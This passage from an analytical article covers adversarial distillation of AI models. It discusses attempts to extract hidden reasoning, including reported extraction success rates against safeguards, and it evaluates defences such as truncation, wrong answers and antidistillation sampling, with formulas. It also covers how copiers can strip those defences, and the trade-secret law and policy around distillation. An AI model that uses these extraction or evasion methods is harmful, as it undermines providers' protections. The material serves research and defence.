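Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining token-level probabilities. He said the same about full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported attempts to extract it, and Anthropic says that Moonshot succeeded. Neither company made a comparable claim about probabilities in these reports. Some APIs do return probabilities, though, and a provider might not notice a customer using them to train a model.

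### What exact reasoning adds to visible text

Most providers of reasoning models show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI described an internal study of how much a copier loses when the full reasoning is hidden. Each training run started from the same pretrained student model and used a teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student had access to the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other trained on what users normally see, which includes final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with software tools.

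After supervised fine-tuning, the student with access to the exact reasoning usually did better than the student trained on visible text, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested. With less, the student trained on visible text did better. *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, from the Indian news site Asianet Newsable, identifies this further training as reinforcement learning. It says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computing to answer a question, but it doesn't mention the reversal at lower budgets.

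One possible explanation is that a student trained on exact reasoning learns to work through problems at greater length, which helps only if it has enough compute to finish. Comparing the lengths of the two students' answers would help test this.

OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit how much offensive cyber capability passes to a student. The results after fine-tuning support this, but the results after reinforcement learning support it less well, and a well-funded copier would probably use both. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning conflict, which makes it hard to tell why a frontier model's reasoning is valuable to a copier.

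The study measured only what exact reasoning adds. Both students had learned from the teacher, so the difference between them doesn't show how much capability passed through visible text. Measuring that would require a student that hadn't trained on the teacher's work at all. The study also didn't compare either kind of text with logits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their systems to make hidden reasoning harder to extract. In OpenAI's tests with automated attackers, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Unknown attacks might succeed more often, and these changes don't affect anyone who trains on visible answers.

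### Nine defences for visible text

A provider can also alter or shorten the visible text. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of this defence in *DistillGuard*. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so its solutions were part of the visible answer. It answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. After each defence had changed these answers, they were used to train the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions.

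Three defences used another model to paraphrase the answers, with increasing freedom to rewrite them. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Of the last three, one removed the reasoning and left only the final answer, and the other two cut each answer off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The table shows the strongest version of each. The programming test is HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, and the mathematics test is MATH-500. The last column shows the accuracy customers would get, calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

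| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Student, conversation (1–10) | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect, and only in mathematics. The other defences often harmed customers more than copiers. Replacing 30% of the answers lowered the teacher's accuracy in mathematics by 18 points and the student's by about one. The strongest paraphrasing also reduced the teacher's programming score from 98.8% to about 87%, because rewriting sometimes broke the code.

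Many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. With 500 mathematics problems and a score near 67%, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 3 points. The student's apparent improvement in programming after training on wrong answers amounts to four problems. A Qwen2.5 model of the same kind as the student judged the conversations, which could have affected the conversation scores.

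The paper measures protection with a ratio that can hide lost gains:

DE = (student's score with the defence) / (student's score without it)

DE stands for distillation effectiveness, and a value near 1 means the defence made little difference to the final score. The student was already capable before distillation, however. Suppose it started at 65.0% and ordinary distillation raised it to 67.8%. A defence that lowered the final score to 66.4% would halve the gain, yet DE would still be 0.98. The ten experiments don't include a student without distillation, so the ratios can't be used to work out how much of the gain each defence prevented.

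Another problem with the result for removing reasoning is that the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't make its final answer wrong. The process may often have deleted the answer along with the steps, or the teacher may have had to answer without working through the problem. If the training data had the same fault, many of the student's mathematics examples contained wrong or missing answers, which could explain part of its fall to 31.4%. Commercial models normally reason first and hide the reasoning afterwards, so customers still benefit from it. OpenAI's study is therefore a better guide to how much hiding the reasoning hinders a copier.

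Jiang tested a copier who asks each question once and trains on every reply. A copier who checks the answers could discard the wrong ones, so wrong answers would probably protect the teacher even less in practice. Jiang also used a teacher and student from the same model family, and suggests that the defences might work better when the two come from different families.

### Choosing text that teaches poorly

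Antidistillation sampling (ADS), the defence that adaptive copiers partly overcame in the tests described earlier, makes a teacher more likely to write tokens that should harm a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the method. For each possible next token t, it calculates a score

s(t) = log p(t)/τ + λ·Δ(t)

and passes the scores through a softmax to get the probabilities from which it draws the next token. Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ(t) estimates how much training on the token would increase a student's loss on some task, such as solving mathematics problems, and λ sets how strongly the defence affects the choice.

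The provider can't train a new student for every possible token, so it uses a small proxy model. It first calculates g, the gradient of the proxy's loss on the task, and makes a second copy of the proxy with its parameters shifted slightly along g. This copy is worse at the task. Then

Δ(t) ≈ (log q₊(t) − log q(t))/ε

where q and q₊ are the probabilities from the original proxy and the worse copy, and ε is the size of the shift. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should move a student towards the worse copy.

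In the four-output example with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, suppose the second token would harm a student and has a λ·Δ of 1.5, while the other tokens have a λ·Δ of 0. The second token's logit rises from 2 to 3.5. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses this token 36% of the time instead of 11%, and its preferred token 60% of the time instead of 83%. The defence can lower the teacher's quality because the model writes its second choice more often. The provider must also run the proxy models alongside the teacher.

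*Antidistillation Sampling* mainly compares its method with ordinary sampling at different temperatures. Raising the temperature also makes a teacher's text less accurate, so a fair test compares students when both methods leave the teacher equally accurate. In that test, students trained on the defended text did much worse than those trained on ordinary samples on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The provider still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

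In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, ADS cost the provider and an adaptive copier about the same amount of accuracy.

A copier who can recognise the altered passages can also remove them, as Libon and colleagues did with long repetitions. Choraria and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that alters fewer sentences and so is harder to detect. DOGe, another defence from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer to build the change into the model, so the provider doesn't need to run a proxy each time the model answers.

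All these methods depend on customers and student models using a response differently. A customer may care only about a correct answer, while a student model also learns from the steps that lead to it. The difference is smaller when the customer wants the steps, as in tutoring, or when the answer is a working program. In Jiang's experiments, none of the nine defences lowered the student model's programming score by more than 2.5 points.

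### Whether outputs are trade secrets

The law may treat hidden probabilities differently from ordinary text. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary answers don't qualify because anyone with an account can get them, even if a copier collects far more than a normal customer would. He says the case would be different if copiers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities.

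By this argument, a provider whose API gives every customer the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens would find it hard to defend those probabilities as a secret. Withholding logprobs could therefore help a provider in court even where it does little to prevent distillation. The legal position is less clear when someone reconstructs hidden probabilities by counting ordinary answers, since any customer can obtain those answers.

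The providers' strongest argument is that copiers use large networks of accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could. A federal appeals court allowed a similar claim to proceed in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which involved mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj considers that case different because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. He also thinks copyright claims are unlikely to succeed, because AI systems can't be authors under American law, and is similarly doubtful about patent claims, because learning from a model's answers doesn't copy a patented method.

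Breaking a provider's terms of service is usually a matter of contract law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, generally hasn't covered it since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. But the Act might apply to someone who uses false accounts to get back in after a provider cuts off their access. Sokhansanj therefore recommends that governments focus on fraudulent access, and warns that new property rights in model outputs would mainly protect large AI companies from competition.

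In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese organisations to distil American models. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. The bill would then need to pass the full House and the Senate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, so the administration's concern is with unauthorised copying.

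In a June report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judged current defences against these campaigns insufficient and recommended measures to detect and deter them. Sokhansanj agrees that providers need help with detection but thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as prevention. He proposes an exemption from competition law so that AI companies can share information about suspicious accounts. An existing exemption covers information about cybersecurity threats, but when he wrote in July, Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026. He also suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation makes dangerous capabilities more widely available than open-weight models already do.
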